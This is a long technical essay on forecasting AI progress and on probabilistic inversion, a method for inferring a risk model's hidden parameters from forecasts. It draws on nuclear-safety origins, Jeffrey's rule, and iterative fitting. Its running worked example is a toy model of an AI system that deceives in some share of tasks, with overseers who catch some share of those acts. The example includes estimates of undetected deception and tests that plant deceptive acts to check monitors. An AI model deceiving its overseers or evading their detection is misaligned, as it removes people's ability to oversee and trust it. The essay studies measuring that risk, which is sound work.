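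On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the prospectus described where the company's research is heading.

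A forecasting question about whether Anthropic would declare the threshold met by the end of November therefore had a clear answer, but whoever wrote it would still have needed to specify which source to check. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days after the filing, so a question tied to either page might have resolved the other way.

The doubling itself is much harder to observe. The baseline includes the progress Anthropic would have made without significant help from AI, and nobody can measure that directly once its researchers use AI. In August, the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations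 leaned towards thinking it had not. When estimates are this close to the threshold, the date of an announcement depends a good deal on how cautious the company is.

It makes sense to let expectations count, because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmark results show it, and a company that waits for those results may act too late. But the declaration is then itself a forecast, which makes it a poor outcome to score other forecasts against. Outsiders also cannot fully assess it, since Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from reporting some of the company's forecasts for future models. An analyst would do better to treat the declaration as the opinion of one unusually well-informed forecaster with a commercial interest in how investors and regulators see the company.

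Some thresholds are barely observable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so its preference will probably stay hidden. The update links this threshold to METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Automated Coder threshold is therefore closer to a hidden parameter inferred from the observable time horizon.

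### How accurate the forecasts have been

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Most forecasters have expected AI capabilities to progress more slowly than they did.

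The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included four questions about AI performance that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
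| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Although the participants were pessimistic about some technology, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. It cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. An analyst therefore can't assume that forecasts on a new subject will err in the same direction as earlier ones. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk.

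The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth survey, the first to return to an earlier question.

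LEAP's early forecasts also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment below the post notes that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems. One more or one fewer correct solution would have changed the score by almost seven percentage points, so the size of the forecasting error is less certain than its direction.

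*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous open problems that carry a $1 million prize each. The survey ran in August and September 2025 and included 277 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof. A 60% forecast for 2040 is compatible with an early success, so this result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers missed much more clearly, since its median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

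That survey appears in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

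Todd expected faster progress than most but still forecast far too low a score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for the error. It was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

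This is one participant's retrospective, and many of the questions depend on the same trend, so the misses are not independent. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

The blogger titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread one long, complex question, and recommends separating their beliefs about AI progress from their beliefs about the panel's accuracy. The institute changed the wording in its report but maintained that the problem did not affect its main findings. An inversion would be more sensitive to a misreading, because it treats each number as an answer to the exact question in the risk model.

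### How slow forecasts distort the hidden parameter

If the forecasts are too slow, probabilistic inversion will find hidden parameters that describe a slower world, however well the analyst does the mathematics.

Todd's FrontierMath forecasts make a convenient illustration. Assume that the log-odds of a score p rise in a straight line, at a hidden rate g per year:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + gt

Todd forecast 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (taken here as the end of the year). The log-odds are −0.75 and 3.48, a rise of 4.23 over four years, so g is about 1.06 a year. The actual scores were 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Their log-odds are −0.41 and 2.75, a rise of 3.16 in roughly nine months, or about 4.2 a year. The rate inferred from the forecasts is about a quarter of the rate calculated from the actual scores.

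Two scores are too few to estimate the real rate well, particularly so close to the top of the benchmark. But the inversion was correct, since a line with g = 1.06 reproduces both forecasts exactly. Adding forecasters with the same bias would not have solved the problem, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people.

The bias can also distort the estimate of a parameter that the forecasters judged correctly. Suppose they correctly expect overseers to detect deception in 1% of an AI system's tasks next year, but underestimate usage at 10,000 tasks, and so forecast 100 detected acts. The analyst divides those 100 acts by a better usage forecast, 100,000 tasks, and gets a detected rate of 0.1%. For any given d, the inferred deception rate q is then ten times too low. Asking the forecasters for the detected rate, or for their forecasts of both tasks and detected acts,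 would avoid this error.

An analyst could adjust the forecasts for past errors, or give more weight to people with better records. But corrections can go out of date. Todd had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports being more accurate afterwards, so speeding up Todd's later forecasts to match the earlier misses could make them too fast. Researchers have also mostly measured errors in forecasts of AI capabilities. Forecasts of incidents or deceptive behaviour have no comparable record, so an analyst has little basis for adjusting them up or down.

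## Probabilistic inversion: definition, formula and a worked case

After collecting forecasts of an observable, the analyst's last step is to infer the hidden parameters from them, which is called inversion. Nuclear safety analysts developed the mathematics for this in the 1990s because their experts could judge measurable quantities, but their computer models took abstract coefficients as inputs.

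### Origins in nuclear safety

The models were MACCS, from the United States, and COSYMA, from Europe, which both estimate the risks of hypothetical accidents at nuclear installations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commission of the European Communities began a joint study of the models' uncertainties in 1991, according to Harper's *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis*. *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty* describes the study's eight panels of American and European experts, who covered subjects from the movement of radioactive material through the air to the food chain and late health effects.

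A plume of radioactive material widens as it drifts downwind. Kraan (2002), in *Probabilistic Inversion in Uncertainty Analysis and related topics*, describes the formula that the study used for its sideways spread σ_y at a distance z from the source:

σ_y = A_y · z^(B_y)

To use the formula, an analyst needs values for the coefficients A_y and B_y. Neither has an obvious physical meaning, and the units of A_y depend on the value of B_y. Researchers can measure the spread, however, by releasing a tracer into the air and seeing how wide the cloud becomes. In the study, experts therefore estimated the spread at five distances, and analysts worked out the coefficients.

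For one type of weather, the experts' combined median width was about 95 metres at a distance of 500 metres, with a 5% chance of less than 33 metres and a 5% chance of more than 195. At 30 kilometres the median was 2,820 metres, and the corresponding limits were 1,100 and 8,250. A single pair of coefficients, A_y = 0.55 and B_y = 0.83, comes within about 7% of all five medians. But one pair gives only one width at each distance, so the analyst needs a distribution over pairs to reproduce the experts' ranges as well.

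The experts could answer using any model of the plume, or none. This matters because models often rest on assumptions that the experts reject, as Du, Kurowicka and Cooke point out in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*. An expert who thinks the formula for σ_y is wrong can still say how wide the plume will be. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) gives a more general reason for asking about measurements. It treats uncertainty as something that observation removes, so a statement of uncertainty should concern the result of a possible observation. Kraan counts a quantity as observable even if measuring it is impractical, but forecasts about AI need a stricter standard.

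Analysts have since used the method outside nuclear safety. *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty* includes examples from environmental modelling and banking, and *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* uses inversion to combine two analyses of Antarctic ice loss this century.

### The formal problem

Let X stand for the hidden parameters, G for the risk model and Y for the observable, with the distribution that forecasters gave it. Du and colleagues define probabilistic inversion as finding a distribution for X such that

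G(X) ∼ Y

where ∼ means "has the same distribution as". In the small deception model, X is the pair (q, d), the deception rate and the share detected, and G multiplies the two to give the detected rate r. If chance also affects the outcome, the analyst can include the chance element as a further component of X.

Sometimes the problem has no solution. The deception model can produce only three detected rates, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If forecasters give any probability to a rate of 3%, their forecast is *infeasible*, meaning that no distribution over the model's parameters can reproduce it. The analyst then has to change the model or accept an approximate match.

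More often there are too many solutions. In one of Kraan's examples, the observable is the difference between two hidden numbers, and the forecast is that the difference is certainly zero. Any distribution over pairs of equal numbers reproduces this forecast, whether both numbers are 1 or both are a million.

To choose among the solutions, the analyst needs a *starting distribution* over the hidden parameters, held before using the forecasts. Running it through the risk model gives an *implied forecast* of the observable, which mathematicians call the push-forward. The implied forecast usually differs from the forecasters' own, so inversion adjusts the starting distribution until the implied forecast matches theirs.

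### The formula for one observable

With a single observable, the adjustment takes one step. For every setting x of the hidden parameters,

new(x) = start(x) × f(G(x)) / m(G(x))

Here start(x) is the starting density at x, and new(x) is the density after the inversion. G(x) is the value of the observable that the model gives for x, f(G(x)) is the forecasters' density at that value, and m(G(x)) is the implied forecast's density there. When the possibilities are separate cases, as in the deception model, the formula uses probabilities instead of densities.

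The ratio f(y)/m(y) divides the forecasters' probability of an outcome y by the probability that the starting distribution implies. If forecasters think an outcome is twice as likely as the starting distribution implies, the formula doubles the probability of every setting that leads to it. The settings that lead to y start with a total probability of m(y), so multiplying each by f(y)/m(y) brings their total to f(y). The new distribution therefore reproduces the forecast exactly, and it sums to 1 without further correction.

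Kraan derived this formula for the nuclear study. Butler, Jakeman and Wildey (2017) reached it from Bayesian statistics and engineering models in *A Consistent Bayesian Formulation for Stochastic Inverse Problems Based on Push-forward Measures*. Their approach is now called data-consistent inversion, and Jiang, Butler and colleagues (2026) use it in *Iterative Data-Consistent Inversion with Multiple Push-forward Constraints*.

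### The deception example

Suppose the analyst has no initial reason to favour any of the four worlds in the deception model and gives each a probability of 25%. Two of the worlds produce a detected rate of 1%, so the implied forecast is 25% for r = 0.1%, 50% for r = 1% and 25% for r = 10%. Forecasters instead give 20%, 70% and 10%. These figures are invented for illustration.

| World | Starting probability | Detected rate r | Implied forecast of r | Forecasters' probability of r | Ratio | New probability |
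|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1%, d = 10% | 25% | 0.1% | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 20% |
| q = 1%, d = 100% | 25% | 1% | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 35% |
| q = 10%, d = 10% | 25% | 1% | 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 35% |
| q = 10%, d = 100% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 10% | 0.4 | 10% |

The inversion lowers the probability that q is 10% from 50% to 35% + 10% = 45%. The change is small even though the forecast was fairly confident, because the forecasters put most of their probability on r = 1%, which is compatible with either value of q.

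The inversion also makes q and d dependent, although they were independent at the start. The probability that overseers detect everything is now 35/55, or about 64%, if q is 1%, and 10/45, or about 22%, if q is 10%. If an analyst reported only the separate probabilities for q and d, this dependence would be lost and the result would no longer match the forecast. Kraan likewise inverts the plume forecasts into a joint distribution over A_y and B_y.

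The link between q and d matters for decisions because it affects the expected rate of undetected deception. That rate is q × (1 − d), which is 0.9% in the world where q = 1% and d = 10%, 9% in the world where q = 10% and d = 10%, and zero in the others. Its average is about 2.5% of tasks under the starting distribution and about 3.3% after the inversion, even though the average of q falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. The forecasters slightly lowered the overall probability of frequent deception but raised the probability of the world where deception is frequent and overseers miss most of it.

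A realistic risk model has too many settings to list in a table, so the analyst draws a large sample from the starting distribution, runs each draw through the model, estimates the density m from the outputs and gives each draw a weight of f/m. This avoids having to solve the model's equations backwards. In Butler and colleagues' numerical tests with one observable, the error shrank in proportion to N^(−2/5), where N is the number of draws, however many hidden parameters the model had. At that rate, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 300 times as many draws. The rate worsens as the number of observables grows, and matching several separate forecasts requires other algorithms.

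Forecasters also rarely supply a complete density. The nuclear experts gave their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Kraan shows that the same formula works for intervals. The analyst divides the forecasters' probability for each interval by its implied probability, then weights every setting whose output falls in that interval by the ratio. Within each interval, the new forecast keeps the shape of the implied one, so that shape comes from the starting distribution and the model.

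### What the starting distribution must allow

The formula fails if forecasters give a positive probability to an outcome whose probability is zero in the implied forecast. The ratio would divide by zero, and no reweighting can raise a probability of zero. The starting distribution must therefore imply a positive probability for every outcome the forecasters consider possible.

Reweighting can fail even when every outcome has a parameter setting that produces it. Kraan gives an example in which two hidden numbers, each between 0 and 1, are also the two observables. The starting distribution is uniform over all pairs, while the forecasters are certain that the two numbers will be equal. Every pair of equal numbers is a possible parameter setting, but together these pairs form the diagonal of a square, which has zero probability under the uniform distribution, so reweighting cannot reproduce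 the forecast.

Jiang and colleagues check whether the starting distribution allows every outcome the forecasters consider possible. If it does, the weights f/m average to 1 across draws from it. In the deception example, the average is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. If the analyst had ruled out the world where q = 10% and d = 100%, the average would be 0.9, because no remaining world would produce r = 10%, an outcome to which the forecasters gave a 10% probability.

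Analysts often accept an average within 0.1 of 1, to allow for sampling error. That tolerance is too loose for many questions about AI risk, where the outcome that matters most may have a forecast probability of 1%. If the model excluded that outcome, the average would be 0.99 and the check would still pass. An analyst can catch this error by comparing the forecast with the implied forecast for each rare outcome.

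### Why choose this solution

Other probabilities would fit the forecast as well as the new ones of 20%, 35%, 35% and 10%. For example, 20%, 60%, 10% and 10% also put a total of 70% on r = 1%. The reason to use the formula is that it changes the starting distribution as little as the forecast allows.

The usual measure of change is *relative information*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For separate cases it is

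I(new | start) = Σ new(x) ln(new(x) / start(x))

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Kraan proves that the formula gives the unique solution with the smallest relative information, by splitting the total into two parts:

I(new | start) = I(f | m) + Σ f(y) · I(new given y | start given y)

The term I(f | m) measures how far the forecast is from the implied forecast. It is the same for every solution, because every solution must reproduce f. The sum measures how much the analyst has changed the relative probabilities of settings that lead to the same outcome. It cannot be negative, so its best possible value is zero, which a solution reaches only if it leaves those relative probabilities unchanged. The formula leaves them unchanged because it multiplies the probabilities of all settings with the same outcome by the same ratio.

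For the deception example, I(f | m) is about 0.099, so the formula's solution has a total of about 0.099. The alternative of 20%, 60%, 10% and 10% has a total of about 0.297. The extra 0.198 comes entirely from favouring one of the two worlds with r = 1%, which the forecast did not require.

The result does not depend much on this measure. Jiang and colleagues prove that the formula's solution is optimal for every f-divergence, a large family of measures that includes relative information. Under some of these measures, though, other solutions can score equally well. For example, total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 10% the same score as the formula's solution.

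Minimal change is a good principle if the starting distribution fairly represents what the analyst knew. But the equal split between the two middle worlds came from that distribution, and no forecast of r alone could have changed it, so the principle is not evidence that the split is correct.

### Jeffrey's rule

Philosophers call this calculation Jeffrey's rule, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. In a standard example, an observer glimpses a cloth by candlelight. The cloth looks green but might be blue, and the observer cannot name any statement that the glimpse has made certain. Jeffrey's rule uses the observer's new probabilities for the colours to update the probabilities of everything else.

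For a claim A and the possible values y of the observable, the rule is

new P(A) = Σ P(A given y) × f(y)

where P(A given y) comes from the starting distribution. Let A be the claim that q is 10%. Its probability is zero if r is 0.1%, 50% if r is 1%, and 100% if r is 10%. The rule gives 0 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% + 1 × 10% = 45%, as before.

The inversion formula and Jeffrey's rule always give the same result. If a setting x leads to outcome y, then start(x)/m(y) is the probability of x given y under the starting distribution, and both methods multiply that probability by f(y). Butler and colleagues also derive their formula this way, keeping the conditional probabilities from the starting distribution because the distribution of the observable provides no information about them.

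This step can go wrong when the forecasters know more than their forecast conveys. Suppose they gave 70% to r = 1% because they had seen an audit in which overseers caught nearly every deceptive act. The audit is strong evidence for the world with q = 1% and d = 100%, so an equal split between the middle worlds is no longer reasonable. But the analyst receives only three probabilities for r, which would look the same if the forecasters had instead extrapolated last year's rate. Asking the forecasters for their reasons would reveal the difference, as would a second question about detection, such as what share of deliberately planted deceptive acts the overseers will catch.

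### How inversion differs from Bayesian updating on data

Bayes' theorem answers a different question. It starts from data that somebody has observed and uses the probability of those data under each setting of the parameters, called the likelihood:

posterior(x) ∝ start(x) × P(data given x)

The symbol ∝ means the analyst rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose reviewers eventually confirm 100 detected deceptive acts in 10,000 tasks. This count is extremely improbable if r is 0.1% or 10%, so nearly all the probability moves to the two worlds with r = 1%, half to each. The probability that q is 10% is then 50%.

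The answer is the same whether the analyst updates from the original 25% for each world or from the inverted 20%, 35%, 35% and 10%, because the two middle worlds are equally likely in both. In this example, the forecast of the detected rate no longer affects q once the rate is known, so inversion is useful only before then.

Multiplying each starting probability by f and rescaling, as though the forecast were a likelihood in Bayes' theorem, does not generally reproduce the forecast. In the deception example this gives about 12%, 41%, 41% and 6%, so the implied forecast for r = 1% is 82%, although the forecasters said 70%. The two worlds with r = 1% already made that outcome more likely in the starting distribution, and multiplying by f counts this advantage again on top of the forecasters' own view. Dividing by m removes the advantage. Du and colleagues prove that multiplying by f alone reproduces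 the forecast only if the implied forecast was uniform to begin with.

Cooney and White (2023) found the same problem in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models*, where an expert judges median survival time. Multiplying the expert's opinion by a uniform starting distribution over mean survival time reproduces that opinion, but using a uniform distribution over the death rate does not, because it favours short survival times. They correct for this by dividing out the density that the starting distribution implies for median survival time.

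Repetition makes the error much worse. Ten forecasters who have read the same news story might all give 20%, 70% and 10%. An analyst who multiplies by each forecast in turn will end up 99.9998% sure that r is 1%, although every forecaster thought there was a 30% chance of something else. Inversion changes nothing after the first forecast, because the implied forecast already matches and every ratio is 1.

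Another mistake is to treat an average forecast as a measurement. The forecasters' average for r is 1.72%, equivalent to 172 detected acts in 10,000 tasks. If the analyst enters 172 as a real count, Bayes' theorem again makes r = 1% practically certain, because the calculation assumes that someone has examined 10,000 tasks. Cooke and Goossens similarly criticise older methods of combining experts' point estimates because those methods came from the processing of physical measurements, and an expert's assessment is not a physical measurement.

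An analyst can treat a forecast as data, but the likelihood must then describe how probable it is that these forecasters would give this forecast in each possible world. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a review of ways to turn expert knowledge into starting distributions, calls this the supra-Bayesian approach. Suppose the probability of the forecast is 30% in worlds where r is 1% and 10% in the others. Bayes' theorem then gives the four worlds 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so the probability that q is 10% stays at 50%.

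The supra-Bayesian approach lets the analyst discount forecasters who tend to be wrong, but it requires a good idea of how their forecasts relate to the truth. There is almost no record from which to learn this for deceptive behaviour. Inversion avoids the requirement by accepting the forecast as it stands. The forecast then completely replaces the analyst's own view of the observable, even where that view was better informed. Butler and colleagues warn against using their method when the prior is more reliable than the information about the outcome. A forecast as slow as Todd's for FrontierMath would affect the estimates of the hidden parameters without any discount.

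Even for ordinary measurements, the two methods can give different answers. Butler and colleagues compared them on a model that turns a hidden number λ, uniform between −1 and 1, into an output λ^p. The information about the output was a bell curve centred on 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For p = 1 the methods agreed, since the implied forecast was uniform. For p = 5, inversion approximately reproduced the bell curve, but Bayes' theorem gave a result between the curve and the implied forecast. About 55% of the starting probability leads to outputs within 0.05 of zero when p is 5, which pulls the Bayesian result towards zero. Both results are valid because Bayes' theorem treats the curve as measurement error around one true value, whereas inversion treats it as the distribution that the output must have.

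### Fitting a prior to predictions

Statisticians have developed their own method, *prior predictive elicitation*, for getting a Bayesian model's prior from judgements about observables. An expert gives probabilities for future data, and the analyst looks for a prior that would make the model give the same probabilities. The analyst usually chooses the prior's general form in advance, such as a bell curve, and adjusts only a few numbers that set its centre and width.

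*Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (Hartmann, Agiashvili et al., 2020) presents a method that divides the possible outcomes into categories and has an expert give a probability for each. The method assumes that these stated probabilities contain random error around the prior's predictions, and chooses the prior that makes the expert's statements most probable. It also estimates a precision, α, which is high when the prior's predictions are close to the stated probabilities. Allowing for error is an advantage over exact inversion, because someone who says 70% might easily have said 65%.

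They tested the method on five doctoral students in computer science, using a model of human growth. The students gave probabilities for the heights of males at birth and at ages 2.5, 10 and 17.5, and also tried to judge the model's parameters directly. All five were more comfortable with the questions about height. For the one student whose results the main text reports, average adult height was 174.5 cm in the prior based on predictions and 176.2 cm in the prior based on direct answers, compared with 174.6 cm in a published fit to real data. For height at a point in adolescence, the predictions gave 162.8 cm and the direct answers 129.1 cm, compared with 162.9 cm in the published fit. But the direct answers did better on one of the model's growth-rate parameters, and a study of five people is weak evidence of how often predictions will work better.

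The choice of form can matter a great deal. Suppose an analyst of the deception model considers only priors in which q and d are independent. Let a be the probability that q is 10% and b the probability that d is 100%. To match the forecast, the prior must satisfy

ab = 10% and (1 − a)(1 − b) = 20%

These equations have two solutions, one with a at about 77% and b at about 13%, and the other with the values reversed. The same forecast is therefore consistent with either a 77% or a 13% chance of frequent deception, compared with 45% from the inversion. Both priors fit perfectly, so α would not reveal the ambiguity. Hartmann and colleagues note that a unique answer requires different priors in the chosen family to give different predictions. This requirement is clearly a problem here, although they suggest that it may not be one in practice.

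Mikkola and colleagues found that almost all methods based on observables worked only for particular kinds of statistical model, and that many methods for several parameters were hard to use beyond textbook examples. They concluded in 2021 that practical, general tools were still fairly far off. A risk model for AI deception is unlikely to match a standard statistical model, so inversion by reweighting is better suited to it, because this method only requires running the model forwards.

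### Bayesian melding

*Bayesian melding* is closer still to probabilistic inversion. Jiang and colleagues note that it leads to a similar formula, through heuristic arguments based on logarithmic pooling, a way of averaging probability distributions. Pooling treats the implied forecast m and the forecasters' distribution f as two opinions about the same observable and combines them:

pooled(y) ∝ m(y)^(1 − w) × f(y)^w

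The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the influence given to the forecasters. The analyst uses the pooled distribution in place of f in the inversion formula. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary inversion, and setting w = 0 leaves the starting distribution unchanged. In the deception example, equal weights give pooled probabilities of about 23%, 61% and 16% for the three detected rates, and the probability that q is 10% becomes 46.6%.

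Melding makes sense when the implied forecast contains real knowledge, for example because the analyst built the starting distribution from earlier tests of the AI system. It is harder to defend here, because the implied forecast of 25%, 50% and 25% came only from giving four worlds equal probability, not from any study of the detected rate. Giving that forecast half the weight would dilute the forecasters' knowledge with an arbitrary modelling choice.

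## Combining several forecasts and handling conflict

The forecast of the detected rate r left the deception rate q uncertain, with a 45% chance that q is 10%. Forecasting a different observable may be more informative. Suppose the developer plans to plant deceptive acts among an AI system's outputs and count how many the overseers catch. Suppose also that overseers catch planted and real acts at the same rate d, which is a strong assumption. Forecasters give a 60% chance that the count will show d = 10% and a 40% chance that it will show d = 100%. These figures, like the others for this model, are invented.

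The probabilities of the four worlds must now match both forecasts. Only one world produces r = 0.1%, so it must have a probability of 20%, and only one produces r = 10%, so it must have 10%. The two worlds with d = 10% must add up to 60%, which gives 40% to the world where q and d are both 10%. That leaves 30% for the world where q is 1% and overseers catch everything. The probability that q is 10% is therefore 40% + 10% = 50%. No other set of probabilities matches both forecasts, so the starting distribution no longer affects the answer, as long as it gave every world a nonzero probability.

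### Re-weighting a sample

Simple subtraction won't work for a risk model with a dozen parameters and a dozen forecasts, but analysts can use the same method as for a single forecast. They run the model on many draws from the starting distribution, then re-weight the draws so that the weighted results match every forecast at once.

Du and colleagues demonstrate this on the plume model from the nuclear study, using the experts' forecasts of plume width at 500 metres and 1 kilometre. They drew 10,000 pairs of coefficients, with A_y uniform between 0 and 1.5 and B_y uniform between 0.5 and 1.3, and calculated both widths for each pair. The experts' percentiles give four intervals at each distance, so every draw falls into one of 16 cells. At the start, about 45% of the draws were in the cell where both widths exceed the experts' 95th percentiles. The experts had given only a 5% chance of a width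 that large at each distance.

After 200 rounds of re-weighting, the four intervals had the required probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% at both distances, and the overcrowded cell had fallen below 5%. The two coefficients started out independent but became strongly negatively correlated, because a plume with a high A_y stays within the experts' range only if its B_y is low.

All draws in the same cell receive the same weight, because the forecasts don't distinguish between them. Some cells were empty from the start. For example, no draw was in the top interval at 500 metres and the bottom interval at 1 kilometre, because a plume cannot get narrower as it drifts. Re-weighting can't fill an empty cell, so if a cell is empty only because the sample is small, the analyst needs more draws.

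### Fitting one forecast at a time

*Iterative proportional fitting* is the standard way to find the weights. The analyst adjusts the weights to match one forecast exactly, using the one-observable formula, and then adjusts the new weights to match the next forecast. This usually upsets the first match a little, so the analyst keeps cycling through all the forecasts until the changes are negligible. *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (Shi and Estep, 2026) traces the method to survey statistics, where researchers re-weight a sample so that each population group's share matches the census.

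In the deception example, the earlier inversion gave the four worlds probabilities of 20%, 35%, 35% and 10%. The two worlds with d = 10% add up to 55%, so to fit the new forecast, the analyst multiplies their probabilities by 60/55 and the other two by 40/45. The probabilities then no longer fit the forecast of r, so the analyst adjusts them again to restore that fit.

| World | Before | After fitting the forecast of d | After fitting the forecast of r again | Exact solution |
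|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1%, d = 10% | 20% | 21.8% | 20% | 20% |
| q = 1%, d = 100% | 35% | 31.1% | 31.4% | 30% |
| q = 10%, d = 10% | 35% | 38.2% | 38.6% | 40% |
| q = 10%, d = 100% | 10% | 8.9% | 10% | 10% |

One round raises the probability that d is 10% from 55% to 58.6%, and after three rounds it is 59.9%.

The mathematician Imre Csiszár proved in 1975 that, for a finite sample sorted into cells, this procedure converges if some solution puts no probability in the cells that were empty at the start. The limit is then the solution with the smallest relative information.

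Convergence is harder to prove for continuous distributions. Jiang and colleagues published a proof in 2026, but Shi and Estep found a gap in it. The proof needed the observables' joint distribution to have a density relative to the distribution they would have if they were independent. Many models don't meet this requirement. In the full plume study, two coefficients determine the widths at five distances, so the possible sets of widths form a two-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. Five independent widths would have zero probability of falling on that surface, so the required density doesn't exist.

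Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the gap in a note of November 2026 and corrected the theorem by adding a condition. The condition uses relative information to measure both the size of each adjustment and the overall change in the observables' joint distribution from the start. It requires the overall change to keep coming arbitrarily close to the sum of the adjustments' sizes, or to fall below it. They concede that this can be difficult to check directly. Even without the condition, they prove that the fit to every forecast becomes exact in the limit, as long as some solution lies at a finite relative information from the starting distribution. The condition is needed to show that the distribution over hidden parameters converges to the solution with the least change.

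Shi and Estep prove convergence under conditions that are easier to check but can be very restrictive. One version limits how far the forecasts depart from the implied forecasts and how strongly the observables depend on one another. It measures this dependence by a number δ, which is 0 if the observables are independent and 1 if learning one of them can completely change what to expect of the rest. If the ratio of forecast to implied forecast varies by at most a factor of two for each observable, then by their formula δ must be below 0.5 for two forecasts and below about 0.07 for three. The deception example has δ = 1, because d is certain to be 10% if r = 0.1% and certain to be 100% if r = 10%.

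The fitting still works in the deception example because Csiszár's result covers any finite set of cases. It also covers a finite sample with interval forecasts, which an analyst would usually use for the calculation. The correction therefore matters more for theory than for practice, and Jiang and colleagues report that it does not change their algorithm or numerical results.

### Averaging the adjustments

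PARFUM ("parameter fitting for uncertain models") is an alternative that treats the forecasts symmetrically. The analyst adjusts the current weights to each forecast separately, averages the results and repeats. In the deception example, the weights 20%, 35%, 35% and 10% already fit the forecast of r, so adjusting to it changes nothing. Adjusting them to the forecast of d gives 21.8%, 31.1%, 38.2% and 8.9%. Averaging the two sets gives 20.9%, 33.1%, 36.6% and 9.4%, which puts the probability that d is 10% at 57.5%. After three rounds that probability is 58.8%, so PARFUM is slower here than iterative proportional fitting.

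Du and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are feasible, PARFUM can converge only to a distribution that matches all of them. They also prove that its steps shrink towards zero, but this does not guarantee convergence, since ever smaller steps can still add up to an unlimited distance. Shi and Estep note that the convergence of an averaging scheme of this kind remains unproved, though there is some empirical evidence for it.

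PARFUM's solution is not always the closest to the starting distribution, though the difference can be small. In the plume example with two distances, the relative information was 0.8219 for PARFUM and 0.8166 for iterative proportional fitting. Du and colleagues recommend iterative proportional fitting for feasible problems. PARFUM is more useful when the forecasts conflict.

### When no distribution fits

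Suppose forecasters had given a 95% chance, instead of 60%, that d is 10%. The world where q is 1% and d is 10% would still have a probability of 20%, so the world where both are 10% would have 75%. The two worlds with r = 1% must add up to 70%, so the world where q is 1% and overseers catch everything would have −5%. A probability cannot be negative, so the forecasts are infeasible.

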